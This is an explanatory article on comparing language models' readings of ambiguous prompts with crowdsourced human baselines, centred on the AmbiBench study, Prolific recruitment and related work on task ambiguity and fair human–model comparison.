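# Crowdsourced human baselines for how language models interpret ambiguous tasks

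## Why researchers ask people what an ambiguous prompt means

A human baseline is the set of answers that a specified group of people give to a test, used as a reference for a model's answers. In research on large language models, researchers often recruit these people online and pay them for a few minutes' work. The participants read the same prompt as the model, and researchers compare their answers with the model's. The method is especially useful when a prompt is unclear, because a list of correct answers is then a poor guide to what a sensible reader would do.

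*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt in which the reader has to label sentences X or Y without knowing what the letters stand for. "The hawk is in the canyon" is labelled X, and "The director is in the museum" is labelled Y. The reader then has to label "The hiker is in the meadow." The two labelled sentences support two rules equally well. If X marks an animal, the answer is Y, since a hiker is a person. If X marks an outdoor place, the answer is X.

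Tamkin and colleagues counted X as the correct answer to this prompt. But they chose the deciding feature at random for each test, so another test could show the same two sentences with the same labels and count Y as correct. Readers can't see which feature was chosen, so a reader who answers Y here isn't being unreasonable.

Ordinary requests have the same problem. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) studied models that turn plain English into SQL, the language for querying databases. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The daily prices are $3 and $1, which average to $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50 instead. Both calculations fit the request. All four models they tested averaged the daily prices,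 and only two mentioned that there was a choice.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models, usually accept only one answer to an ambiguous question. Xu and colleagues examined 79 questions from BIRD, a widely used SQL benchmark, that each had two valid interpretations with different results. Accepting both raised the accuracy of the four models they tested from 25% to 57%. They conclude that a score on these questions measures agreement with the benchmark's authors rather than correctness.

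### Task ambiguity and ambiguous inputs

The hiker prompt is a case of task ambiguity, meaning that its instructions and examples fit more than one task. The reader must infer the intended task, which is the one the author had in mind. A reading is any interpretation that the wording allows.

An input can be ambiguous even when the task is clear. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone," which doesn't contain enough information to determine whom "her" refers to. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) studies this kind of ambiguity by comparing how people and models judge whether "they" in a Reddit comment is singular or plural. The models' prompt explained the types with short examples, so any remaining ambiguity was mostly in the comment.

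The two problems need different fixes. Only more context, not a longer explanation of the task, could show whose phone it was. In the hiker example, one clause in the instructions ("X if the sentence mentions an outdoor place") is enough. Everyday requests are harder to classify because the words "average rental price per day" are both the instruction and the text with two meanings. Such requests count as task ambiguity because each meaning calls for a different calculation.

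A wrong guess can do more harm when a model acts on it. Tamkin and colleagues also tried a prompt in which an employee asks for commands that create online storage for named users. Both worked examples happened to pair a Japanese name with a data center in Japan, which left it unclear where the storage for Margaret Richards should go. The model they tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes switched, and it switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. An employee skimming a long command could easily miss this. Newer systems make related mistakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a 2026 study, gave vague instructions in 69 families of tasks to OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, which carry out software work on their own. Uncertainty about which target an instruction referred to was the main source of actions on the wrong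 one.

### What a language model receives

A language model receives a prompt as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A researcher can read the finished answer or, with some models, look up the probabilities of X and Y, as Tamkin and colleagues did.

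A prompt can describe the task in an instruction, such as "Translate the following word into German", or show it through in-context examples, which are worked examples placed before the question. For instance, a prompt might pair "hello" with "hallo" and "please" with "bitte", then give "cat" with a blank. These examples do not retrain the model, and their effect ends with the prompt. Wording matters a great deal in both styles. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the opposites of the same words in several ways, and its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four. A comparison between a model and people therefore also tests the particular wording used.

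Further examples tend to narrow the choice of task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a proof of this for a formal measure of ambiguity, A:

E[A(x₁ ∘ x₂)] ≤ A(x₁)

Here x₁ is the original prompt, x₂ is a continuation drawn at random from those that x₁ makes probable, and ∘ joins the two. E is the average over such continuations, and the guarantee holds only for that average. Adding "The worm is in the river" with the label X to the hawk and director examples would not resolve the ambiguity, since a worm is an animal and a river is outdoors, but a label on the hiker example would.

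When the examples in a prompt fit two different tasks, the model still gives an answer, often a predictable one. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes prompts in which two features explained the labels equally well. When those features were the sentiment of a text and a surface feature such as its punctuation, GPT-3 models strongly favored sentiment.

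Asking a model the same question again does not reliably reveal that a prompt is ambiguous. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each of several short, underspecified Python tasks. All ten programs behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set. Consistent answers therefore do not show that the prompt was clear, and researchers need a standard from outside the model to judge its interpretation.

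### Three standards for a model's reading

Researchers can compare a model's interpretation of an ambiguous prompt with the task the author intended, with what an ideal reasoner would infer, or with what people do when they get the same prompt.

For anyone building a product, the obvious standard for judging a model's interpretation is the task the user intended, because that is what the user wants. It is also easy to score against. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, hid full task descriptions behind vague requests and found that models identified the right one 22–32% of the time on average, compared with 48% for people. Under this standard alone, a reader can be marked wrong for lacking information that the prompt never contained. Without the figure for people, it would be hard to know how much of the models' failure came from the vagueness of the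 requests.

A correct answer can also come from misreading the task. Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment in which people and models solved puzzles by working out how one colored grid turns into another, then stated the rule. Among correct solutions, people stated the rule that the puzzle's author intended about 90% of the time and models about 70%, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The models' other rules were either wrong or fit the examples but missed the intended idea.

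An ideal reasoner weighs every candidate task by the evidence for it. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, which Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, applied to a game where players see a few numbers and judge which other numbers belong with them:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

In this formula, h is a candidate rule and X is the set of examples. The prior, P(h), is the plausibility of the rule before any examples, and P(X | h) is the probability of seeing those examples if the rule holds. The sum runs over all candidate rules h′. For the hawk and the director, both rules predict the labels equally well, so the result depends only on the priors. A reasoner with no prior preference gives each rule a probability of one half, which makes the standard good at exposing false confidence. The standard also sets an upper limit on performance,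 since a perfect reader should make no more mistakes once there are enough examples to rule out one task.

The ideal depends on what the reasoner assumes, however. For example, the numbers 2 and 8 could illustrate either even numbers or powers of two. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and seven powers of two, counting 1. If somebody drew the examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, 2 and 8 are (50/7)², or about 51, times as probable under powers of two as under even numbers. If somebody picked the numbers first and then checked that they fit, this advantage disappears.

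Bazigaran and Sohn tested both assumptions against existing data from human players, on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers). The distance between people and the Bayesian model was 0.36 with random draws and 0.33 without them. For o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, the distances were 0.56 and 0.65. Adjusting the Bayesian model's prior to favor mathematical rules reduced its distance from people to 0.30, but an ideal tuned to human answers is no longer an independent check on them.

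The reasoner must also assume something about the author. In the Rational Speech Act model, which *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) summarizes, a cooperative speaker chooses words for their usefulness, and the listener uses Bayesian inference to work out the meaning. Not every speaker does this. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports on people and models that followed building instructions from either a "pragmatic" speaker, who relied on context to fill the gaps, or a "literal" one. Both people and models were less certain about incomplete instructions from the literal speaker. Someone who sees only a prompt on a survey page has no history with its author to help them interpret it.

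Researchers can measure how people interpret an ambiguous prompt without a theory of priors or speakers. These measurements are relevant because the people who write prompts are used to having other people read them. They can also correct researchers' intuitions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people coped well with irrelevant instructions that earlier work had assumed would confuse them.

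A common reading is not necessarily correct. If 60 people out of 100 went by the hiker's location, the other 40 would not have made an error, since none of the 100 could know what the author meant. The result would also describe only those 100 people under the conditions in which they answered, which is why the definition of a human baseline requires a described group. Even so, the human baseline is the only one of the three standards that is informative for the hiker prompt, because the author's choice was random and the ideal reasoner has no preference between the readings.

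### How a crowdsourced study runs

Crowdsourcing means splitting work into small pieces and offering it to many people online. Many earlier studies, including the one by Webson and colleagues, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk. "Requesters" posted small jobs, "workers" chose among them, and requesters had 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. Jobs often paid a few cents (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Amazon closed the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026, after 21 years, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) set out the final payments. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat an MTurk study on the platform where it first ran.

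Prolific, which by its own account dates to 2014, was built to connect researchers with registered people who take part in studies for pay. In *What's New*, a company update from April, Osbourne (2026) put the pool at more than 245,000 people active in the previous 90 days.

A researcher first builds a survey page with outside software such as Qualtrics. For the hiker prompt, the page would need little more than a consent form, the two labelled sentences, the unlabelled one and a box for the answer. The researcher then posts the study on Prolific, giving the estimated time, the pay and the number of places. Participants may already have answered questions about themselves, such as their age, nationality and first language, and the researcher uses those answers to choose who can see the study, which is called pre-screening. Prolific's guide for researchers, *Recruit participants*, lists three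 kinds of sample. A standard sample is open to everyone who passes the filters, a quota sample balances the sexes, and a representative sample follows census data for the United Kingdom or the United States.

Participants who choose the study open the survey, agree to the consent form, answer the questions and return to Prolific, sometimes with a completion code to prove they finished. The researcher reviews each submission and approves or rejects it, and participants are paid if it is approved. Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour.

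The answers stay in the survey software because Prolific does not store them. Each participant has an anonymous 24-character ID, which lets the researcher match answers to a submission without learning a name. For the hiker prompt, the file could have just one row per person, with the ID, the prompt version and the letter the person typed. The researcher gives the model the same versions and adds its letters in the next column.

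## The AmbiBench experiment with participants from Prolific

The hiker prompt comes from AmbiBench, a benchmark of six small labelling tasks that Tamkin and colleagues built at Stanford University to compare people with language models. They ran two experiments with it. In the instruction experiment, each reader saw two labelled sentences and labelled a third. Some readers got an instruction that named the deciding feature, and others got one that withheld it. In the 20-example experiment, the feature always stayed hidden, and the reader labelled 20 sentences, seeing the correct answer after each one.

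An unrelated benchmark has the same name, so a recent score "on AmbiBench" may come from that one instead. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents that operate a phone, using 240 tasks in 25 apps. The tasks have four levels of clarity, from step-by-step directions down to requests such as "Order a hamburger meal", where a good agent should ask a simulated user which burger to buy.

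### The sentences and the instructions

Every sentence in AmbiBench has two features, either of which could determine the label. Tamkin and colleagues wrote one template for each of three pairs of features, and a program filled the gaps with words from short lists.

| Pair of features | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor) | The [subject] is in the [location]. | The surveyor is in the lagoon. |
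| Pronoun (he or she) and leader (religious or secular) | [He or She] is in the [indoor location] with the [leader]. | She is in the courtroom with the bishop. |
| Noun (proper or common) and verb (negated or not) | [Noun] [verb] in the [indoor location]. | Serena Williams was not in the laboratory. |

AmbiBench is meant to be the simplest test that still lets researchers control how ambiguous a prompt is. It leaves out features such as capital letters and full stops, which people might find much easier to represent than models do.

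The instruction came in two versions. The informative version named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a proper noun and 'Y' otherwise." The uninformative version had the words "[category withheld]" in place of the feature. With that instruction added, the complete hiker prompt looks like this:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.

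The hawk is in the canyon.
>X

The director is in the museum.
>Y

The hiker is in the meadow.
>
```

This is the "arrow" layout. A second layout put "Q:" before each sentence and "A:" before each label, and the model scores are averages over the two layouts.

In every prompt in the instruction experiment, as in the hiker prompt, two rules fit the labelled sentences but gave opposite answers for the third sentence. The program randomized the order of the sentences and the letter assigned to each value.

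Because of that random choice of letters, the uninformative instruction was sometimes wrong. It implies that X marks the presence of something, but X could just as easily mark a sentence without a negation or without a proper noun. One sample prompt in the paper labels "The student was not in the hotel lobby" as X and a sentence about LeBron James as Y. The sentence left to label is about Christopher Nolan, who "could not be in the house." Someone who trusted the instruction might look for something only the X sentence contains, settle on "not", and answer X. But the deciding feature was whether the sentence had a proper noun, so the correct answer was Y.

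Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the odd phrase in brackets affected the results. They replaced it with "wug", an invented word, and two OpenAI models, davinci and text-davinci-002, scored the same. They tested only models this way, so the check can't show whether the brackets distracted people.

### What the participants did

The aim was to treat people as much like language models as an online survey allows. Participants saw the same prompts as the models. They typed X or Y into a text box instead of picking from a list, because a list might have primed them and because a model also has to produce its own label.

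Each person in the instruction experiment answered one prompt, and each person in the 20-example experiment worked through one set. Unlike a model, a person who had already done a few would know what kind of puzzle to expect, so their score would partly measure practice. To prevent this, the researchers filtered Prolific IDs so that nobody took part twice, even across different studies. They paid participants $12 to $13 an hour.

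The 20-example experiment had 96 participants, 16 for each feature, who gave 1,920 answers in total. The instruction experiment had 33 participants with the informative instruction and 51 without it, and each gave one answer. If they were split evenly over the six features, each feature had five or six people with the instruction and eight or nine without it, which is too few for precise figures. Each model answered 720 prompts for each kind of instruction and 720 sets of 20 examples.

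The appendix describes the group of 51 as receiving the "unambiguous instruction," which would mean that both groups got a clear task. "Unambiguous" is almost certainly a slip for "uninformative," since the experiment had only two kinds of instruction and the group of 33 had the informative one. The version that Tamkin and colleagues published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023 contains the same word.

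In pilot runs, participants quit the survey because the lack of guidance confused or frustrated them, though Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many. In response, the researchers added three statements before the experiment. First, they asked participants to continue the pattern as well as they could, using the instructions and examples. Second, they explained that the screen after each prediction would show the correct answer, which might differ from the participant's. Third, they said that the pattern might become clearer over time and that any text in brackets stood for information they had left out on purpose.

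Pilot participants also gave feedback on the survey, and the researchers added keyboard shortcuts for moving through it more quickly. Participants could not go back and change an answer.

The models received none of the three statements. "Continue the pattern" is a useful hint because it implies that there is a pattern and that the labels aren't arbitrary. The remark about brackets also keeps participants from suspecting that the survey page is broken. Tamkin and colleagues list people's need for this extra orientation among the study's limitations.

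### How well an ideal learner would do

Tamkin and colleagues also compared people and models with an ideal learner they call a Bayesian oracle. Even this learner gets some of the 20 sentences wrong, because it has to guess at first.

After "The hawk is in the canyon" with the label X, the animal rule and the outdoor rule are both still possible. A later sentence separates these rules only if it has a human outdoors or an animal indoors. The program chose the subject and the location independently, with equal chances for each value, so half of all sentences separate them. The task is still ambiguous after n labelled examples only if none of the n − 1 sentences after the first one did so. For n of at least 1, the probability of this is:

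P(still ambiguous) = (1/2)^(n−1)

The paper's oracle has perfect accuracy once the examples have settled the task and 50% accuracy until then. Its chance of labelling the next sentence correctly is therefore:

1 − 1/2 × (1/2)^(n−1) = 1 − (1/2)^n

A truly ideal learner would do better than this. While two rules are still possible, they often predict the same label. After the hawk sentence, for example, "The bear is in the river" gets an X under both rules, so there is no need to guess. Half of all sentences are like this. An exact Bayesian learner gets all of them right, plus half of the rest, which makes 75% while the task is ambiguous. Its overall chance of being right is:

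1 − 1/4 × (1/2)^(n−1) = 1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

| Labelled examples seen | Task still ambiguous | Paper's oracle | Exact Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The paper's oracle and the exact learner both score 50% on the first sentence, before they have seen any labels. Over all 20 sentences, the oracle averages 18.5 correct answers and the exact learner 19. The difference is small overall but large early on, when a reader could easily beat the oracle.

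A reader can also score fairly well without working out the right feature. For example, a reader might decide after the hawk sentence that X means "animal" and ignore the later labels. Half the time this guess is right, and every answer after the first is correct. When it is wrong, about half of the answers are still correct by coincidence. A group of such readers would average 75% from the second sentence to the last, so 75% is a more informative baseline than the 50% expected from pure guessing.

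These calculations are somewhat unfair to people because they are for a learner who already knows which two features could define the task. The participants didn't know this, so a score below the oracle's doesn't prove that they reasoned poorly. Someone might reasonably wonder whether X stands for dangerous animals, or for sentences with a certain number of words, and would need more examples to rule these ideas out. Tamkin and colleagues note as a limitation that their tests involve only two possible tasks, when a real request could fit many more.

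### Results with and without a clear instruction

When the instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six. Two large OpenAI models further trained on data from human feedback, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, scored nearly as well. The other models did relatively poorly. They included davinci, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but no feedback training, and smaller models that had it, so neither size nor feedback training was enough alone.

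When the instruction hid the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%. The program picked the correct rule at random, so any strategy that produces an X or a Y is right half the time on average. A hundred people who all went by the hiker's location would average 50%, as would a hundred who flipped a coin. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the scores to readers who understood the format and then chose between X and Y at random. Accuracy in this condition can't distinguish random choice from a shared interpretation, although the answers themselves could.

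Some models scored below 50% because they gave answers such as Z, a problem with the format rather than the choice of task. By the end of a 20-example set, even the smallest models reliably answered X or Y.

The exception was negation, where people scored 100% without being told what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, find "not" especially noticeable. If so, the perfect score reflects a preference rather than greater skill, since a group that always went by the negation would get every negation prompt right and every proper noun prompt wrong.

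Models have strong preferences for some features over others, such as GPT-3's preference for sentiment over punctuation. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* reports that a clear instruction or a meaningful label can push a model toward another feature, but that a strong bias is hard to overcome. AmbiBench's labels, the letters X and Y, don't favor either feature, so a reader's own preference can easily show in the answers.

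### Results over 20 examples

The ranking changed when people and models had to work out the feature from the labels. To the researchers' surprise, text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, and text-davinci-003 beat them too. People did about as well as AI21's 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Jumbo and OpenAI's much smaller curie. All the models fell well short of the oracle, and so even further short of the exact Bayesian learner.

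Larger models did not always score higher. Curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, consistently beat davinci, which was about 26 times as large. Feedback training lowered the score of the curie-sized model but greatly raised that of the davinci-sized one. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of written instructions, often answered with a noun when the prompt used the arrow layout. It still scored close to chance with the question-and-answer layout.

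Tamkin and colleagues looked for signs that the human scores reflected a lack of effort and found none. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task, or 12 to 24 seconds per sentence, which is plenty of time to read and think about seven or eight words. Their answers did not look like random guesses. Many left thoughtful comments, and one wrote of being "back in high school with Ms. Langston's English class."

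This is good evidence against bots and people who typed letters just to get paid. It is weaker evidence against lapses of attention halfway through, which would hardly change the total time and might not stop someone from leaving a cheerful comment at the end. The instruction experiment helps a little. Its participants came from the same platform and almost always labelled the sentence correctly when they knew the feature, so the sentences and the typing were not the obstacle, although these participants had to concentrate for only one question.

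Text-davinci-002 did better than 96 Prolific participants, who each did the task once, for a few minutes, with no practice. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this "superhuman performance" because the participants were a sample from one particular population, and fatigue or distraction may have affected them over 20 examples.

The model may have been trained on similar tasks. Tamkin and colleagues further trained davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, then tested it on the other two, repeating this for each pair of features. The extra training closed the whole gap with text-davinci-002, and the retrained model appeared to do better over the first eight examples. As a control, they trained davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, which removed the ambiguity, but this made no difference to its performance.

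The improvement therefore came from experience with ambiguous examples, and a few hundred prompts were enough. OpenAI had not released the training data for its feedback-trained models, but some of it paired instructions with worked examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same skill from them. The human participants had no such training, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who were new to the task. Nobody knows how well they would have done on a fifth or tenth set.

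Models could also label examples correctly without being able to name the task. After the 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 what the withheld category was. Its successor, text-davinci-003, tended to reply that it needed more context, so they asked it for its "best guess". The models sometimes gave the right answer for religious leaders and proper nouns but did poorly on the other four features. The paper does not report asking people the same question, so these answers have no human baseline.

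### Newer models

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, davinci and curie from its public service on January 4, 2024, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison with the same models. There appears to be no published AmbiBench score for a newer model. Tamkin and colleagues released the prompts with their code, so a new study could reuse them, but it would need new participants as well as new models to test both under the same conditions.

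The closest later comparison is *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025). It reuses a 2016 experiment in which people learned the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy." Participants saw up to five colored shapes at a time, picked out the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answer. The rule for the word could be as simple as "blue" or could depend on the other shapes in the group, as in "the only medium-sized object." About 22 people worked on each list of examples. Loo and colleagues described the same shapes to language models in words.

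Accuracy on the last quarter of the shapes, when a learner has had time to find the rule, depended on the kind of rule:

| | Rules about a shape's own features | Rules that could involve other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 did better than people on rules about a shape's own features, which resemble the rules in AmbiBench, where text-davinci-002 had also done better than people. GPT-4 did worse than people on rules that could involve comparisons between shapes. A model's lead on one simple kind of puzzle is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on another. The comparison favors people in one respect, because Loo and colleagues followed the 2016 study in excluding participants who finished fewer than five groups of shapes or whose accuracy was far from the average.

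GPT-4 was also asked to state its rule, and its answers were better than those Tamkin and colleagues had got from older models. For the simpler rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but by the end of the list that rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. Often the model had found a different rule that fit most of the examples, which is possible when the examples are ambiguous. There is no comparable figure for people. In the 2016 study, the researchers asked participants for their rules but found the descriptions much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be using.

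Yang and colleagues looked inside models for the cause of such mix-ups. They identified components whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. When a prompt asks for capital cities, for example, some of these components produce words like "cities." Prompts that led to correct answers activated them more strongly. When a prompt's examples were ambiguous, such as a list of products and companies that could also be read as products and countries, components for the competing task could become active and lead to the wrong kind of answer. Strengthening the components for the intended task corrected the answers to some of the failed prompts. Most of this work used simple tasks and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

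More recent models can still fail badly when a prompt leaves something out, though on a very different test. *LHAW* (2026) measured how often models completed a long task in at least one of three attempts, before and after the researchers made the request less specific. In 50 cases, the missing detail was critical to the outcome. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed all of these tasks with the full request, but only 14% each with the vaguer one. In 20 other cases, the change was harmless, and all five models tested still completed at least 90%. When the models could ask a user about the critical details, GPT-5.2 recovered to 76% and Opus 4.5 to 70%. In AmbiBench, neither the participants nor the models could ask questions.

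## Giving people the prompt that the model sees

A person and a model can face different tasks even when they read the same prompt. People who open a survey page have to work out what it is for, where to put their answer and when it will end. They also assume that the researcher has a purpose and look for clues to it. Over a series of questions, they remember some of the earlier ones and get tired. In AmbiBench, participants needed three orienting statements that the models never received.

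A model gets the whole prompt at once, so it doesn't have to remember the first example when it reaches the last. But a small change of layout can hurt its performance, as the arrow layout did with T0++. Researchers can also score some models on the probabilities of the possible answers, which they can't do with people in a survey.

The usual advice, as in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), is to give people and models similar tasks and instructions. Researchers still have to decide which differences matter.

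### Auxiliary task demands

Children sometimes fail a test of an ability they have, for example because they misunderstand the question or have to remember too many things at once. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea from psychology to AI. An auxiliary task demand is anything that makes a test harder but isn't part of the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the same sum into a story adds an auxiliary demand, because the child also has to understand the story.

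Hu and Frank gave 13 openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, two versions of the same tests. One question asked for the price of a coat, given that a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer, $1.50. In the other, it got credit if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong one, $3. For grammar, Hu and Frank asked the model which of two sentences was more correct in the demanding version, and checked which sentence had the higher probability in the other.

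The models generally did worse on the more demanding versions, and the drop was larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. So when a small model falls short of a human baseline, the question format could be part of the reason. Hu and Frank leave open how far the pattern extends beyond the sizes they tested.

Ambiguous prompts complicate the idea, because understanding the task is part of what the researcher wants to measure. With the hiker prompt, the test is how people choose between the animal and the outdoor place. Realizing that the arrow marks where the answer goes is an auxiliary demand. Ideally, orienting text would explain only the arrow, but a phrase such as "Continue the pattern" also hints at the task.

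Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers tend to forget auxiliary demands when they test models. They call this "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. Few people would assume this about a student who knew the material but panicked in the exam.

One example is a grammar test with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun. People did better than models on this test in a study by Lakretz and colleagues, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

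Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a fair comparison needs similar auxiliary demands for people and models. Identical conditions don't guarantee this. If a puzzle involves counting through a scrambled alphabet, for example, a person can look back at the alphabet and count along it, but many language models count unreliably unless they can run code or reason step by step. Some models also solve a problem only if they can write out intermediate steps, so having to answer at once handicaps them much as losing pen and paper would handicap a person.

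Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions to stop a model's defenders from explaining away any failure by calling its cause auxiliary. The demand has to lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. A researcher can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again. Independence is harder to settle, especially for ambiguous prompts. If a good reader ought to be able to guess the task from a bare survey page, orienting text gives away part of the answer.

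### Choices in setting up the test

Orienting text that only people see is the easiest difference to fix. In *IDEA* (2024), a study of rule learning, people saw the same prompt as the models plus an overview of their role. Researchers can add such an overview to the model's prompt, or run the model with and without it to see whether it changes the results.

Practice items can get people used to a task's format without teaching them the answers. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), Prolific participants did two practice items and then read only one test sentence, to avoid effects from fatigue and learning. They saw each word for 400 milliseconds, couldn't go back to a word they missed, and had five seconds to answer the question that followed. A language model can draw on every word of a sentence when it answers, so even this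 careful design gave people a harder memory task.

People and models should get the same information from feedback. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), both had to pick out the right tangram, a figure made of geometric pieces, over many rounds. The models' prompts included the correct answer to every earlier round. People learned only whether their own choice was right, so after a mistake they still didn't know the answer. This problem doesn't arise when the only possible answers are X and Y, because "wrong" means that the other letter was right.

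*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) provides a closer match. People on MTurk and models learned to answer "left" or "right" to four invented words. The same procedure generated sessions of up to 320 trials for both, and people saw the result after every response. However, the main analyses included only people who got at least 80% right, so they can't show how well an ordinary participant would do.

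The answer format matters too. AmbiBench's text box avoided the hints that a list of options would give, but it also allowed useless answers. Letting a model generate its own answer is equivalent to giving a person a text box. Comparing the model's probabilities for X and Y is more like giving a person two buttons, because neither method allows an answer of Z. If a study compares typed human answers with model probabilities, only the humans can make format mistakes.

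Researchers can also screen people and models the same way, so that they don't compare attentive people with unfiltered model answers. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), 3 of 120 Prolific participants failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who aren't reading. The researchers gave models the same check. After they discarded GPT-4o's failures and its answers that were off the scale, 2,784 of its answers remained, compared with 3,840 for each of the other models.

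### One test question for each person

Webson and colleagues gave people unusually little help. They wanted to check a criticism of language models from an earlier paper. In that paper, Webson and Pavlick had found that models did about equally well with helpful, irrelevant and misleading instructions, and had argued that models therefore might not use instructions as people do. Their argument assumed that people would do worse with irrelevant or misleading instructions, but they had only tested models.

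The underlying task was natural language inference, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers combined pairs of sentences with four types of instruction to make 194 test questions.

| Instruction | Example | Prompts | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that [second sentence]? | 5 | 60 |
| Misleading | Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news? | 10 | 50 |
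| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 5 | 60 |
| Empty | Only the two sentences | 2 | 24 |

Each person answered one test question with "Yes" or "No" and got no feedback. Four control questions came afterward so that they couldn't influence the test answer. The study collected 597 responses from MTurk workers in the United States over three days. Webson and colleagues excluded 93 people who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds, which left 504, an average of 2.6 per test question. If the exclusions were spread evenly across the prompts, about 13 of the remaining people saw each misleading prompt and about 31 saw each of the others.

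For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentences that had opposite answers under the two possible tasks. In one question, the passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second sentence says that a female rabbit is a buck. The instruction is to judge whether the second sentence shares lots of similar words with the passage. It does, so "Yes" means the person followed the instruction, while "No" means they judged the inference instead, since the claim is false. The hiker prompt works the same way.

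This method infers a person's task from a single word, so mistakes can mislead the researcher. A careless "No" to the rabbit question looks just like a decision to judge the inference. If a share s of people follow the instruction, and people get either task right with probability a, the share of answers that appear to follow the instruction is:

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

If 90% of people follow the instruction and accuracy is 90%, the share of answers that match the instruction is 82%, which understates how many people followed it. If everyone guesses, the share is 50% whatever people were trying to do. Consistent with this, when Webson and colleagues put the 93 fastest people back into the data, the results for all types of instruction moved toward 50%, although the main pattern remained.

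Two control questions tested whether people could do a misleading task such as comparing words, and two tested whether they could do inference. Among the 384 people who made no mistakes on the inference controls and had not rushed, the results were much the same as for the whole group. Poor inference skills therefore don't explain why people scored low on inference when the instructions were misleading. The main results include people who failed a control, because excluding them might have favored people who read instructions in a particular way.

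People largely followed the misleading instructions. When one prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people's accuracy on inference was zero. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, so the models had often done inference when the prompt hadn't asked for it. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, but its results varied widely between prompts.

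Irrelevant instructions had a different effect, because people judged the inference anyway. With a prompt that contained a complaint about grammatical endings, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 each scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Critics of the models had wrongly assumed that people would do clearly worse with irrelevant instructions than with good ones. A model that ignores an irrelevant remark and judges the inference is doing what people do. The results did support the critics' assumption about misleading instructions, so that part of the criticism still applies.

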